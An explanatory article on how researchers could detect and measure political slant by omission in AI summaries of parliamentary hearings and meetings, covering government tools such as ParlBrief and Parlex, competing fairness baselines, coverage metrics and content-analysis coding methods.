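# Measuring political slant through omission in AI summaries of debates, hearings and meetings

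## What does it mean for a summary to lean by leaving things out?

A summary of a political debate can favour one side without saying anything false, if most of what it omits is the other side's material. Minute-takers, reporters and briefing officers have always been able to produce such summaries. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write summaries too, for officials and legislators as well as the public. One model can summarise thousands of debates, so any lean it has repeats across all of them. The research problem is how to detect and measure such a lean.

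A language model has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. When someone gives it a hearing transcript and an instruction such as "summarise this meeting in 300 words", it produces the summary a word or part of a word at a time. At each step, the transcript, the instruction and the text so far determine which continuations are likely. This procedure doesn't require a list of the arguments made or a rule for choosing among them, so there is often no record of why one argument was included and another left out.

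Summaries have to leave some things out. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a two-hour hearing runs to about 18,000 words, and a 300-word summary has room for one word in sixty. Some of what is lost is greetings, points of order and repetition, but some is real argument. A missing point is therefore not evidence of a lean by itself, because a lean depends on whose points are left out and how regularly.

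### The terms

Suppose a parliamentary committee holds a hearing on a fuel tax that government members support and opposition members resist. An *omission* is something said in the source that the summary does not convey, such as an opposition member's warning that rural bus fares will rise. *Emphasis* is the prominence a summary gives to what it includes, through space, order and detail. The minister's case might fill three paragraphs while the reply gets half a sentence at the end. *Framing* is wording and selection that promote one interpretation of the same facts. The summary might call the tax "a clean-air measure" throughout, although half the witnesses described it, just as correctly, as a charge on commuters.

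*Slant* is a systematic difference, over many summaries, in how well a summariser conveys opposing political sides, measured against a stated baseline of what a fair summary would contain. For example, if the baseline is an equal share of each side's points, a year of committee summaries is slanted if it conveys two thirds of the points government members make and one third of the opposition's. Choosing a different baseline can change whether the same summaries count as slanted.

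Two narrower terms apply to any kind of group, including parties. *Inclusion bias* means that a summariser leaves out one group's content more often than another's, as when hearing summaries omit points from small-party members more often than points from large-party members. "Hallucination" usually means content that a model makes up, and *hallucination bias* means that a summariser ascribes invented or wrongly attributed content to one group more often than to another, as when hearing summaries repeatedly say that opposition members demanded the abolition of the tax, though none of them did.

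Slant is easy to confuse with random error. Suppose each side in the fuel-tax hearing makes six points of equal weight, and a summariser picks six of the twelve by lottery. The summary will contain three points from each side only 43% of the time. In 49% of cases one side gets four points and the other two, and in the remaining 8% the split is five to one or worse. A member whose side gets one point out of six has a fair complaint about that summary, but no evidence of slant, because the lottery favours neither side. Over a few hundred hearings, the two sides' shares will come out nearly even. Slant is the imbalance that remains after such random differences average out. It can be too small to see in any one summary, perhaps an extra point for the government in every third hearing, and still be plain over a thousand.

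A summary can be slanted even if nobody who built or used the system intended it. For example, a model might give more space to whatever comes early in a transcript. If the committee always hears the minister first, the summaries will then favour the government. The cause matters to whoever has to fix the problem, but the effect on someone who reads only the summaries is the same whether or not the slant was intended.

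A summary can be slanted even if everything in it is true. An obvious way to check a summary is to look for support in the transcript for each sentence. A summary made up entirely of the minister's claims, correctly attributed, would pass this check, because the check only covers what the summary includes. Finding omissions requires starting from the transcript and looking for each point in the summary. A summary can also be inaccurate without being slanted, for example if it garbles both sides' figures equally often.

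### Who uses such summaries

Canadian federal departments must send their senior officials a summary of a parliamentary committee meeting within three hours of its end. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Federal departments test AI tool to help monitor what Parliament is doing* that there are 46 standing committees and that most meet twice a week when Parliament is busy, which comes to more than 90 summaries. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, built a tool called ParlBrief to speed up the work. An internal memo that Hemmadi obtained estimated the time saved at one hour per summary and 520 staff hours a year.

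The most recent official account of ParlBrief is *The ParlBrief Transcription Tool, by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* (2026), a Canada School of Public Service video of a talk by Kelly Fletcher, ISED's deputy director of parliamentary affairs. An official pastes in the link to a meeting, and the software extracts the audio, transcribes it, matches the speakers to their names, corrects the transcript and generates a summary, all in about 15 minutes. Fletcher described ParlBrief as still in testing, with summaries in English only and no date for general release. The school published the video on 22 May 2026, but Fletcher talks about 2026 as if it were still to come, so the description may be some months older.

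ISED relies on its staff as the safeguard. Officials use ParlBrief's output to write the final report, and a manager reviews it. In a pilot that began in May 2025, four departments ran the tool on old committee meetings, and Hemmadi reported that testers compared its summaries with human-drafted ones to "ensure accuracy and relevance". Such a comparison can expose omissions that the human drafter did not also make. Review under a three-hour deadline is a weaker protection. An official who watched the meeting may well notice a missing argument, but Fletcher said ParlBrief was built partly because several committees meet at once and the team struggles to follow them all.

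Fletcher judged the summaries generally quite accurate but acknowledged that on complex motions the tool "misses some important details". Those details may or may not belong to one party more than another, and neither Fletcher nor Hemmadi mentions a test for this. ISED planned to report the pilot's results in winter 2026 in an internal government document.

It is not certain which model writes the summaries. Hemmadi named Command R+, from the Toronto company Cohere, and said that OpenAI's Whisper transcribes the discussion and a model from the French company Mistral rates its tone. In the Canada School of Public Service talk, Fletcher refers only to OpenAI models similar to ChatGPT. Fletcher may have been referring to the transcription, or ISED may have changed the summariser, since it designed ParlBrief so that staff could swap models easily. Anyone measuring slant in ParlBrief would need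 to know which model it uses, because a result for one model may not hold for its replacement.

The United Kingdom had a more ambitious tool, Parlex, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has since closed. DSIT's *Parlex*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes a system with about 400 registered pilot users in the civil service. They could search Hansard (the official record of debates) and written parliamentary questions. They could also subscribe to a daily summary of proceedings on chosen topics or ask for a summary of their search results with citations. Ministers' private offices used it to prepare for debates. Teams steering a bill through Parliament used it to gauge members' feeling about the bill, so they wanted to know the balance between the sides.

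Parlex could leave out an argument at two points, the search and the summary. Its search converted each document and query into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and returned the closest matches. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote a summary from those results. If the search missed a speech, the summary could not include it, however even-handed the model was. The system also gave the model information about members, including their party, so a party label could in principle have affected what the model wrote.

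The safeguards were mostly labels and advice. A pink border marked AI-generated text, links led back to the original contributions, and an "about" page warned users never to treat a summary as a definitive source. DSIT acknowledged that summaries might "miss crucial context" and listed regular quality checks as one remedy. The links were useful to readers who doubted a sentence in the summary, but much less so when the summary left out a speech altogether, since nothing on the screen would prompt readers to look for it. DSIT was still evaluating the tool, and its record describes no comparison between parties.

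Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reported the closure on 5 May. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, had told a parliamentary committee by letter that DSIT was shutting Parlex and several other internal pilots. He said newer, widely available platforms had overtaken some of them. The letter is evidently the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), dated 1 April. However, a copy of the official page *Building better government* archived on 2 July 2026 still gives Parlex over 700 active users and does not mark it as retired, though it does mark Redbox, another of the closed tools. The latest usage figures on the page run only to March, before the letter, so probably nobody had updated the entry.

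Officials can still get AI summaries of Hansard without Parlex. Its developers released a connector, Parliament MCP, that lets existing language models search the parliamentary record. Officials who use it depend on whatever safeguards their chosen product has. The evaluation of Parlex may never appear, because the government has decided to dismantle DSIT (Computer Weekly, *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?*, 2026).

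Other British tools handle material from outside Westminster. Consult, which is still in development, sorts responses to public consultations into themes. *Building better government* reports that officials have tested it on 26 live consultations. Minute transcribes and summarises public-sector workers' conversations, and was trialled with 400 users in 22 local authorities, according to the UK government's *innovation and prototyping* page.

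Figures for parliaments worldwide are much coarser. About 88% of parliaments report using AI, according to a preliminary figure for 2026 in *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments. That figure covers any use of AI, so it does not show how many parliaments use it to summarise debates. De Vrieze, in *AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process*, lists summarisation among the tasks that parliaments increasingly automate, and elsewhere cites Finland's parliament as one that summarises documents with AI. Irish members of parliament use Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, under controlled conditions, according to the IPU's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026).

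A good deal of parliamentary AI use is informal and undeclared, according to the IPU's account of a May 2026 meeting in Rome of officials from 23 parliaments. Staff and members work through personal accounts, and some members buy tools out of their allowances, outside any institutional contract. There may be no record that a model wrote a summary made that way, let alone of what the model left out. The IPU wants parliaments to manage bias in the tools they buy as well as those they build, but its account of the meeting includes no test of political balance.

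### The rent-cap hearing

A made-up case helps show what such a test would have to measure. A town council holds a hearing on whether to cap rents, and an AI system summarises it.

| | For the cap | Against the cap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who speak | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Share of the words spoken | half | half | all |
| Distinct arguments made | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Arguments reported in the AI summary | 4 | 4 | 8 |

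## What should a fair summary have contained?

The summary of the rent-cap hearing reports four arguments for the cap and four against. That split is proportional to the words spoken, since both sides spoke the same number. But six of the ten speakers supported the cap, so dividing the summary's eight places in proportion to speakers would give supporters 4.8 on average and opponents 3.2. Supporters can therefore complain that they lost out. Opponents can complain too, because they made twelve of the twenty distinct arguments, and dividing the places in proportion to arguments would give them 4.8 and supporters 3.2.

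| Baseline | Places for the cap | Places against | Who gets too little from a 4–4 summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space per side | 4 | 4 | nobody |
| Words spoken | 4 | 4 | nobody |
| Speakers | 4.8 | 3.2 | supporters |
| Distinct arguments | 3.2 | 4.8 | opponents |

Opponents could also put their complaint in terms of coverage. The summary conveys four of the eight arguments for the cap (50%) and four of the twelve against it (33%).

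Collecting more summaries would make each measure of slant more precise, but choosing between the measures requires deciding what the summary is for. Suppose the council held 500 hearings like this one and every summary split four to four. Measured against speakers, the summariser would have a slant of 0.8 of an argument per hearing against the cap's supporters. It would have an equally large slant in their favour when measured against distinct arguments, and none by the other two baselines.

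*Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) reports the same conflict in simulated polls where voters see a short list of other people's arguments before they vote. When every submission gave a reason, the paper's selection rule covered the distinct reasons no better than a random list did, but its lists captured 3.3 times as much endorsement from participants. Whether the rule beats a random list therefore depends on whether a list should reflect the range of reasons or participants' endorsement, and Syed and colleagues call that choice a position on a trade-off "rather than a fact".

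### Equal space and false balance

An equal-space baseline gives each side the same share of the summary, no matter how many people it brings or how long they talk. That suits a yes-or-no vote, where readers want the best case for each answer. But someone has to decide how many sides there are. If one of the four opponents would accept a looser cap, there are arguably three positions, and the supporters' fair share drops from a half to a third.

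A more serious problem is *false balance*, which means presenting two positions as comparable when the evidence heavily favours one. The standard example is climate change. In 2004 Max Boykoff and Jules Boykoff reported that coverage in leading US newspapers diverged from the views of climate scientists, and they blamed the journalistic habit of presenting both sides. Lab Manager's *Majority of Climate Change News Coverage Now Accurate* points out that people still cite the study as if it described the present, although its data end in 2002. Grist reported on later research which found that accurate coverage of the scientific consensus rose from 87% to 92% over 15 years, though several conservative newspapers did much worse.

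False balance in climate change coverage could also lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus, according to research by Megan Imundo and David Rapp described in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022). In their research, emphasising the consensus reduced the weight participants gave to climate change deniers.

These findings support weighting positions by evidence, but then someone must judge which disputes the evidence has settled. Pielke, in *Climate Journalism Is Broken*, argues that the campaign against false balance created its own bias by driving legitimate differences of opinion out of climate reporting. Political questions also tend to mix facts with values. Duck of Minerva's *Can the news ever be impartial?* accuses the BBC of false equivalence during the Brexit campaign for giving the impression that both sides had sound economic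 reasons when very few economists thought so. That criticism is fair on the economics, but it doesn't help decide how much space to give a voter who wanted to leave the European Union for reasons of sovereignty.

The false-balance objection is weaker for summaries of debates than for news reports, because a summary of a hearing describes the hearing rather than the issue discussed. If a witness who denied global warming spoke for half the session, a summary that cut the testimony to one line would mislead readers about what the legislators heard. The summariser could keep the testimony and add a sentence on the scientific consensus, but if nobody at the hearing mentioned the consensus, that sentence would be an addition to the record. UN Geneva's *What is précis-writing?* rules out such additions for United Nations summary records, which include only statements that speakers made. Weighting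 views by evidence therefore suits a briefing on an issue better than a record of a debate.

An analyst can weight arguments by importance without deciding who is right. A summariser with 300 words should drop a complaint about the hearing's start time before it drops a warning that landlords will stop building. But the two sides often disagree about which of the serious arguments matter most. Landlords may think the main issue is new construction, while tenants may think it is eviction, so an analyst who assigns the weights alone can build a slant into the baseline.

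### Counting speakers, words or arguments

Giving each view space in proportion to its number of speakers appeals to a democratic intuition that a view with more supporters deserves more attention. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, drew on the same idea in 2016 when it proposed that broadcasters base decisions about election coverage on evidence of parties' past and current electoral support, according to its *Due impartiality and elections statement*. Turnout at a hearing is much weaker evidence of public support than votes are, and an organised group can fill the room. When Ofcom consulted on its broadcasting code, the safety charity RoSPA complained that "small but noisy groups" often got disproportionate air time.

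A summary can convey how many people hold a view without giving that view more space. The US Federal Reserve's minutes do this with a scale of words from "all" and "almost all" through "most", "many" and "several" to "a couple" and "one". Meade, Burk and Josselyn (2015), in *The FOMC meeting minutes*, counted these words in the minutes of the Fed's interest-rate committee from 2005 to 2014. In the paragraphs on participants' views, the share of these words that indicated near-unanimity fell from almost 60% to about 25%. The rent-cap summary could open by reporting that six of ten speakers supported the cap and then give four arguments for each side. That one added sentence would meet much of the supporters' complaint.

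The Federal Reserve study also shows a limit on what summaries alone can reveal. The share of counting words in the minutes grew over time, and Meade and colleagues concluded that either the committee's views had become more diverse or the minutes had begun to report that diversity more fully. Telling these apart would require comparing the minutes with the transcripts.

Word counts are easy to compute and need no interpretation. They also reflect the chair's decisions about who should speak for how long. But they give more weight to speakers who repeat themselves, and if the rules allow a minister both an opening and a closing speech, a word-based baseline will count the minister's advantage as fair.

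Counting only distinct arguments means a side gains nothing by repeating itself. This baseline suits readers who have to make a decision and want to know the reasons on each side, whoever gave them. But the count depends on how finely the analyst divides the material. "Landlords will sell, so there will be fewer homes to rent" could be one argument or two. If a second analyst merged the opponents' twelve arguments into eight, both sides would have eight, and the same 4–4 summary would become fair by this baseline.

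### Coverage in place of proportions

Researchers long used a proportional standard for summaries of multiple documents, such as news articles or product reviews. If two thirds of the documents came from one group, two thirds of the summary's content should come from that group too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave two reasons for replacing this standard in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*.

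One reason was redundancy. Suppose 67% of a hotel's reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the other 33% are negative and divide evenly among four topics. To fill two thirds of the summary with positive content, a summariser may have to repeat a point and drop a negative topic. The other reason was that one sentence can represent many people. "Most guests liked the view" covers dozens of reviews but counts as only one sentence.

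Li and colleagues proposed *Equal Coverage*, a measure for a single summary. They first split the summary into short sentences that each state one fact. A textual entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, then gives the probability that each document implies each sentence. The average of these probabilities over a group's documents and all the summary's sentences is the group's coverage probability. For K groups, the score is

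EC = (1/K) × Σₖ |p − pₖ|

where pₖ is the coverage probability for group k and p is the coverage probability for all documents together. A score of zero means that every group has the same coverage probability, and higher scores mean less fairness.

In the rent-cap hearing, each speaker's testimony can count as a document and each reported argument as a sentence. Suppose half of each side made each of its reported arguments, meaning three supporters or two opponents. The coverage probability is then 25% for both sides, and the 4–4 summary gets a perfect score. If only one speaker made each argument, the probabilities are 8.3% for supporters and 12.5% for opponents, and the summary favours opponents. The result depends on how many people shared each argument, which the other baselines do not account for.

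Equal Coverage measures how much of the summary a document supports, which can differ from how much of the document the summary conveys. A speaker who made ten points and had one reported gets the same score as a speaker who made only that one point. A summary can therefore have a low score and still omit much more of what some speakers said than of what others said.

Their second measure, *Coverage Parity*, applies to a whole collection of summaries. For every document, it takes the document's coverage probability minus the average for all documents in the same set. It then averages these differences over all of a group's documents in the collection. With Cₖ standing for the differences in group k, the score is

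CP = (1/K) × Σₖ |average of Cₖ|

Coverage Parity is much closer to a measure of slant than Equal Coverage is, because it averages errors before removing their minus signs, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. A summariser that favours tenants one week and landlords the next will do badly on Equal Coverage and well on Coverage Parity, while one that favours landlords slightly every week will do the reverse.

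The researchers compared Equal Coverage with human judgement on 25 summaries of Amazon reviews for which it and the proportional standard gave different results. Annotators' judgements fitted Equal Coverage better in 17 cases and the proportional standard better in eight. This is modest support for using Equal Coverage on politics, since the researchers chose product reviews partly because untrained people recognise a negative opinion more easily than a left-leaning one.

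Changing the measure can also change which model looks fairer. Earlier studies using proportional measures found GPT-4 fairer than GPT-3.5 on political tweets. Li and colleagues found the opposite with Equal Coverage, though the scores were close (0.047 and 0.044). When they ran both measures on the same datasets, the results often disagreed. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) score equal shares and input proportions separately in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, and none of their three model families did well on all five of their fairness metrics.

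The mix of opinions in the source material can also distort a measurement of slant. On the Amazon reviews, most models overrepresented whichever opinion was in the majority. In a collection where most products had bad reviews, such a model would seem to favour opinions because they were negative. The researchers therefore balanced their samples. Anyone who audits summaries from a parliament with a large government majority will face the same problem.

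### Which viewpoints must get a place?

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, offers a different kind of standard. It identifies groups that are too large to leave out, without fixing how much space each side should get. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, developed this standard for elections in which n voters each approve any number of candidates and k candidates win. A committee satisfies *justified representation* if every group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same candidate includes at least one voter who approves a member of the committee. The researchers proved that such a committee always exists. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies the same rule to choosing which online comments appear at the top.

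For a summary, the speakers are the voters and the arguments are the candidates. With ten speakers and eight places, the threshold n/k is 1.25, so any two speakers who share an argument form a large enough group. With only two places, the threshold rises to five. The six supporters meet it and the four opponents do not, so the summary could leave out the opposition and still satisfy the rule. This is a concern for summaries of public comments, because *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) includes minority perspectives in what a good summary should represent.

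Justified representation is also easy to satisfy in an unhelpful way. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) gives the example of a seven-place list in which two very popular opinions alone satisfy the requirement, leaving the other five places unconstrained.

A stricter version, *proportional justified representation*, gives larger groups more places. *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (2018) defines it as requiring that, whenever a group of at least ℓ × n/k voters agrees on at least ℓ candidates, at least ℓ winners are each approved by someone in the group. If every supporter of the rent cap endorses all eight arguments for it and every opponent endorses all twelve against it, supporters are entitled to at least four places and opponents to at least three. These are their speaker-based shares of 4.8 and 3.2,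 rounded down. The eighth place can go to either side, so 4–4 and 5–3 summaries both pass.

This rule works well as a minimum. It can show that a summary has shut out a sizeable group, but a summariser could give the spare place to opponents at every hearing without breaking it. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021) also note in *The Price of Justified Representation* that meeting this minimum may conflict with maximising the number of voters who have at least one approved candidate, and with maximising total approvals.

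### What broadcasters and minute-takers do

British broadcasters work to a standard of "due impartiality". Ofcom's *Broadcast Code Section 5* defines "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme", and does not require broadcasters to divide time equally or represent every argument. As Euromedia Research Group quotes the rule, broadcasters covering major controversies must include a wide range of significant views and give them due weight, either in each programme or across clearly linked ones. Older BBC guidelines said that minority views need not get the same weight as the prevailing consensus, but warned that omitting an important perspective could damage the broadcaster's reputation for impartiality.

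This is sensible advice for an editor, but nobody can calculate a slant score from it, because the editor has to judge how much weight is "due".

Official reporters of debates have firmer rules. Hansard leaves out repetition and corrects obvious mistakes, but it "leaves out nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech", according to the parliamentary manual Erskine May (quoted in Feldman 2025, *Unfit for Hansard?*). This rule is close to a baseline of distinct arguments, though Hansard, unlike a summary, has room for all of them. The Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement* calls for a more strictly verbatim approach to politically sensitive subjects, where an editor's small changes are most likely to cause trouble.

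United Nations précis-writers have to shorten much more. They use their own judgement about what to condense, expand, omit or explain, and routinely drop courtesies, digressions and widely known facts, according to the United Nations' *Précis-writing*. But speakers can ask during the meeting for a particular point to go on the record. Governments can also request a correction within a week, and staff check the request against the sound recording, according to UN Geneva. These procedures let the people with the strongest motive to notice an omission report it, without anyone having to agree on a baseline first.

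Corrections have also restored material to Hansard. Feldman recounts that in 1966 the Chancellor of the Exchequer struck out words that farmers might have taken as a slur. The reporters accepted the change, but the Speaker and Hansard's editor decided this was a mistake, and the words went back in.

### Is neutrality possible at all?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everybody shares. A position halfway between left and right is still a political position, and staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. No one can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Training data and human feedback also introduce biases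 into the model, and a model that is neutral on average may still favour one side in a particular answer.

That last point matters little here, since slant is an average over many summaries. The argument about the halfway position applies directly, because calling the 4–4 summary neutral assumes that the number of speakers and the number of arguments don't matter.

Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. Some, such as refusing to answer, are useless for a summariser, but others are easier to apply. "Reasonable pluralism" means presenting all reasonable viewpoints, at the risk of long answers, false balance and disputes over what counts as reasonable. "Uniform neutrality" means giving consistent answers whoever the user is, so that a government adviser and an opposition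 adviser would get the same summary of a hearing. Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge a philosophical reply to their thesis, that some limited forms of neutrality may be achievable for people who accept the underlying values.

Another of their proposals, "neutrality through diversity", is to have many systems with different biases so that users can compare them. British broadcasting law doesn't let a broadcaster justify its own bias by pointing to other channels. The Russian channel RT argued in court that its programmes did not need to repeat the UK government's perspective. Charles Russell Speechlys, a law firm, explains that the court refused to consider other broadcasters' output because the law requires each service to be impartial itself. Like a viewer with only one channel, an official whose department provides one summarising tool has little to compare it with.

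Disclosure looks more practical. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" showing a system's leanings along several dimensions rather than a single score. A summariser's label could report slant against each baseline. The council's readers would then know that supporters of rent caps get 0.8 of an argument too few when the baseline is speakers and 0.8 too many when it is distinct arguments. For binding votes, Syed and colleagues would go further by publishing the selection rule in advance and letting each voter adjust its weights.

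However, labels have limits. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias. A reader who knows exactly how the rent-cap summary leans also still hasn't seen the eight opposing arguments it left out.

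## How have researchers coded omission and slant in the news?

In *Media bias in presidential elections*, D'Alessio and Allen (2000) pooled 59 quantitative studies of presidential campaigns since 1948 and sorted the biases into three types. A newspaper shows *gatekeeping bias* if it prefers one party's stories when choosing what to print, *coverage bias* if it gives one party more space, and *statement bias* if its reporting favours one party.

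A summary of a debate can have all of these. Gatekeeping is the choice of which arguments to include, coverage bias is a matter of emphasis, and statement bias appears in the wording. (D'Alessio and Allen use "coverage" for space or airtime, not for the share of a side's content conveyed.)

Taken together, the studies showed no significant bias in newspapers and virtually none in newsmagazines. Television network news had small coverage and statement biases, which D'Alessio and Allen considered "probably insubstantial". But these results are averages for whole industries, in which a Republican-leaning paper and a Democratic-leaning one can cancel out. The same could happen in an audit that averaged over several summarising tools, so an official who uses one tool needs the figure for that tool.

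Researchers have to measure statement bias by comparing parties, because campaign reporting is negative about nearly every candidate. In its study of the 2020 campaign, the Shorenstein Center, a media research centre at Harvard, noted that Barack Obama in 2008 was the only presidential nominee since 1984 whose coverage had been substantially more positive than negative.

Other researchers divide the subject differently. In *The Media Bias Taxonomy*, Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature from 2019 to 2022 and complained that authors use different names for similar biases. In *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media*, Nakov, Sencar and colleagues (2021) describe a simpler scheme, which they credit to Tim Groeling. It has only selection bias (what to cover) and presentation bias (how to cover it).

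### Framing and informational bias

Framing involves both selection and presentation. In 1993, the political communication scholar Robert Entman gave an influential definition, which *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) paraphrases as "selecting and signifying specific aspects of an event to promote a particular interpretation". Nakov and colleagues point out that framing can distort a reader's view without any biased expressions. A framing score for an AI summary therefore can't rely on loaded words alone.

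Fan and colleagues built a dataset called BASIL to study two kinds of bias in news articles. They chose 100 news events from 2010 to 2019 and took one article on each from Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Annotators marked passages that tended to affect a reader's feelings about one of the main figures. *Lexical bias* is loaded wording, such as "ham-handedly". *Informational bias* is tangential, speculative or background information that sways readers.

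One Fox News article covered Democratic candidates' demands for the release of the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. It mentioned that several candidates had used the occasion to collect supporters' email addresses. The annotators marked this as informational bias, though the same detail would be harmless in an article about campaign methods.

Annotators marked 1,727 passages as biased, of which 1,249 (72%) contained informational bias. Almost half of the informational bias was inside quotations, where the outlet had chosen whom to quote and which of their words to include. A summary of a debate is mostly reported speech, so the same choice arises throughout.

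*Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* (2024), which uses BASIL to train bias detectors, describes informational bias as selectively including or omitting information, although BASIL's annotators could only mark text that appeared in an article. The annotators used the other articles in each set to settle disagreements about whether a detail was relevant. If a second outlet had included the same detail, it was probably relevant to the event.

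### Content analysis, step by step

BASIL is an example of *content analysis*, the standard procedure for turning texts into counts. A researcher could use content analysis to find which arguments an AI system left out when it summarised several hearings on rent caps.

Researchers first choose a unit to count, and those who study news have used whole articles, sentences, passages and events. For a summary of a hearing, a natural choice is one argument made by a speaker.

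The next step is to write a codebook, the rules for classifying each unit. Haselmayer, Wagner and Meyer (2017), in *Partisan Bias in Message Selection*, studied which party press releases Austrian newspapers reported. They counted a release as reported only if an article named the release's author as a speaker and dealt with the same topic. A codebook for hearings would need a rule for arguments that the summary conveys only in part. If a landlord predicted that building would stop and the summary mentions only "concerns about supply", coders have to know whether to count the argument as included.

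Two people then code the same items separately, without information that might sway their answers. BASIL's annotators did not know which outlet had published each article. Coders of a hearing can usually tell which side made an argument, but the researcher can at least hide which system wrote the summary. Even with blinding, coders' own politics can affect their coding. Fan and colleagues found that annotators sometimes marked the mention of a policy they disliked as negative bias. For example, a liberal annotator might mark a factual statement that a politician supported an anti-abortion law as negative bias against that politician.

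Finally, the researcher measures how well the coders agree. Suppose they classify 100 arguments like this:

| | Coder B: omitted | Coder B: kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: omitted | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: kept | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 arguments out of 100, but some of that agreement could be luck. Each coder chose "omitted" 30% of the time. If they had done so at random, both would have chosen "omitted" for 9% of the arguments (0.3 × 0.3) and "kept" for 49% (0.7 × 0.7), which makes 58% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the coders got from chance towards perfect agreement:

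κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 0.52 is too low to support claims about individual arguments. Of the 40 arguments that at least one coder marked as omitted, both coders marked only 20. The overall omission rate is safer to report, since each coder marked 30% of the arguments as omitted.

Random coding errors tend to hide a slant rather than create one. If two coders each independently get about 11% of arguments wrong, equally often in either direction, they will disagree on about 20%. A true gap of 20 percentage points between the two sides' omission rates will then look like 15 or 16 points.

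Errors that depend on which side made the argument are more dangerous, and kappa doesn't reveal them. Suppose each side made 50 of the arguments and the 20 agreed omissions split evenly between them, but the ten arguments only coder A marked as omitted all came from opponents of the cap and the ten only coder B marked all came from supporters. Coder A would report that the summaries dropped 40% of opponents' arguments and 20% of supporters'. Coder B would report the reverse, and kappa would still be 0.52. Coders with opposite politics might disagree in this way, so a researcher should publish each coder's counts for each side as well as the overall agreement.

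Agreement in published studies depends heavily on the question coders are asked. Haselmayer and colleagues reported 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, for a sample of 500 decisions about press releases. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *All Things Considered*, asked annotators which events in a news article favoured the article's political side, and got a kappa of 0.43. They call this "substantial", which overstates the agreement, since the value is lower than the one in the example.

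BASIL's annotators agreed even less at first. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the passages they marked was 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias. Each annotator's overlap with the final labels was much higher, but the annotators had settled those labels together, so this doesn't show that two new people would agree.

These results are fairly encouraging for research on summaries, because checking whether a summary conveys an argument is much more like checking whether an article reported a press release than like judging whether a passage is biased.

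### The missing list

Omissions in the news are hard to count because nobody has a list of everything an outlet could have reported, which is a bigger obstacle than disagreement between coders.

For a few topics, an outside record can replace the list. *Assumed Transmission in Political Science* compares the New York Times's coverage of American war deaths in five major conflicts with the number of combatants who had recently died, and reports no relationship between the two.

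Haselmayer and colleagues compared 1,496 party press releases from the last six weeks of Austria's 2013 election campaign with 6,512 reports in eight daily newspapers. Plagiarism-detection software found 1,785 pairs of overlapping texts, which coders then read. A release had a 1.2% chance of getting into a newspaper whose readers were most hostile to the party, and a 6.4% chance where readers were most favourable. The researchers could not tell whether newspapers were catering to their readers or following their editors' own preferences, but they had measured gatekeeping directly because they knew which releases the newspapers had turned down.

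*What's in the News* (Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar approach for articles that rework earlier reports. Software would trace reused paragraphs to their sources and show which parts of each source an outlet had dropped. The paper describes the design but reports no results from it.

### Comparing outlets on the same event

When no outside record of an event exists, researchers can combine what several outlets reported about it and use the combined list to check what each one left out. The news aggregator Ground News does a simple version of this in a weekly newsletter of stories that one political side has barely covered. The newsletter had about 115,000 subscribers at the time of an experiment described in *Beyond partisan filters*.

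Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, automated the comparison of an article with other coverage of the same event. They collected articles from 41 outlets and selected 82 controversial events between December 2019 and January 2021. Ten annotators, all from one university laboratory, read an article on each event from a source with little bias, such as Reuters, and then rated the importance of statements from the coverage. The researchers trained language models to predict these ratings. To check an article, their system collects the statements made in all the articles on the event, picks out the very important ones and flags any that have no close match in the article being checked.

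The best model recognised important statements with an F1 score of 89%. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases that it detects. A smaller model scored 62% when it was given only the statement and 87% when it was also given 100 words of background from a neutral article. However, the researchers had discarded statements on which fewer than three quarters of the annotators agreed, and these probably included many whose importance is politically contested.

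A system that scores well at recognising importance may still be poor at detecting bias. Jaradat and colleagues ran the whole system on another 2,453 events and compared each outlet's average number of missing statements with two published sets of bias ratings. The correlations were 0.28 and 0.32, and neither was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the ratings also reflect other kinds of bias, such as wording.

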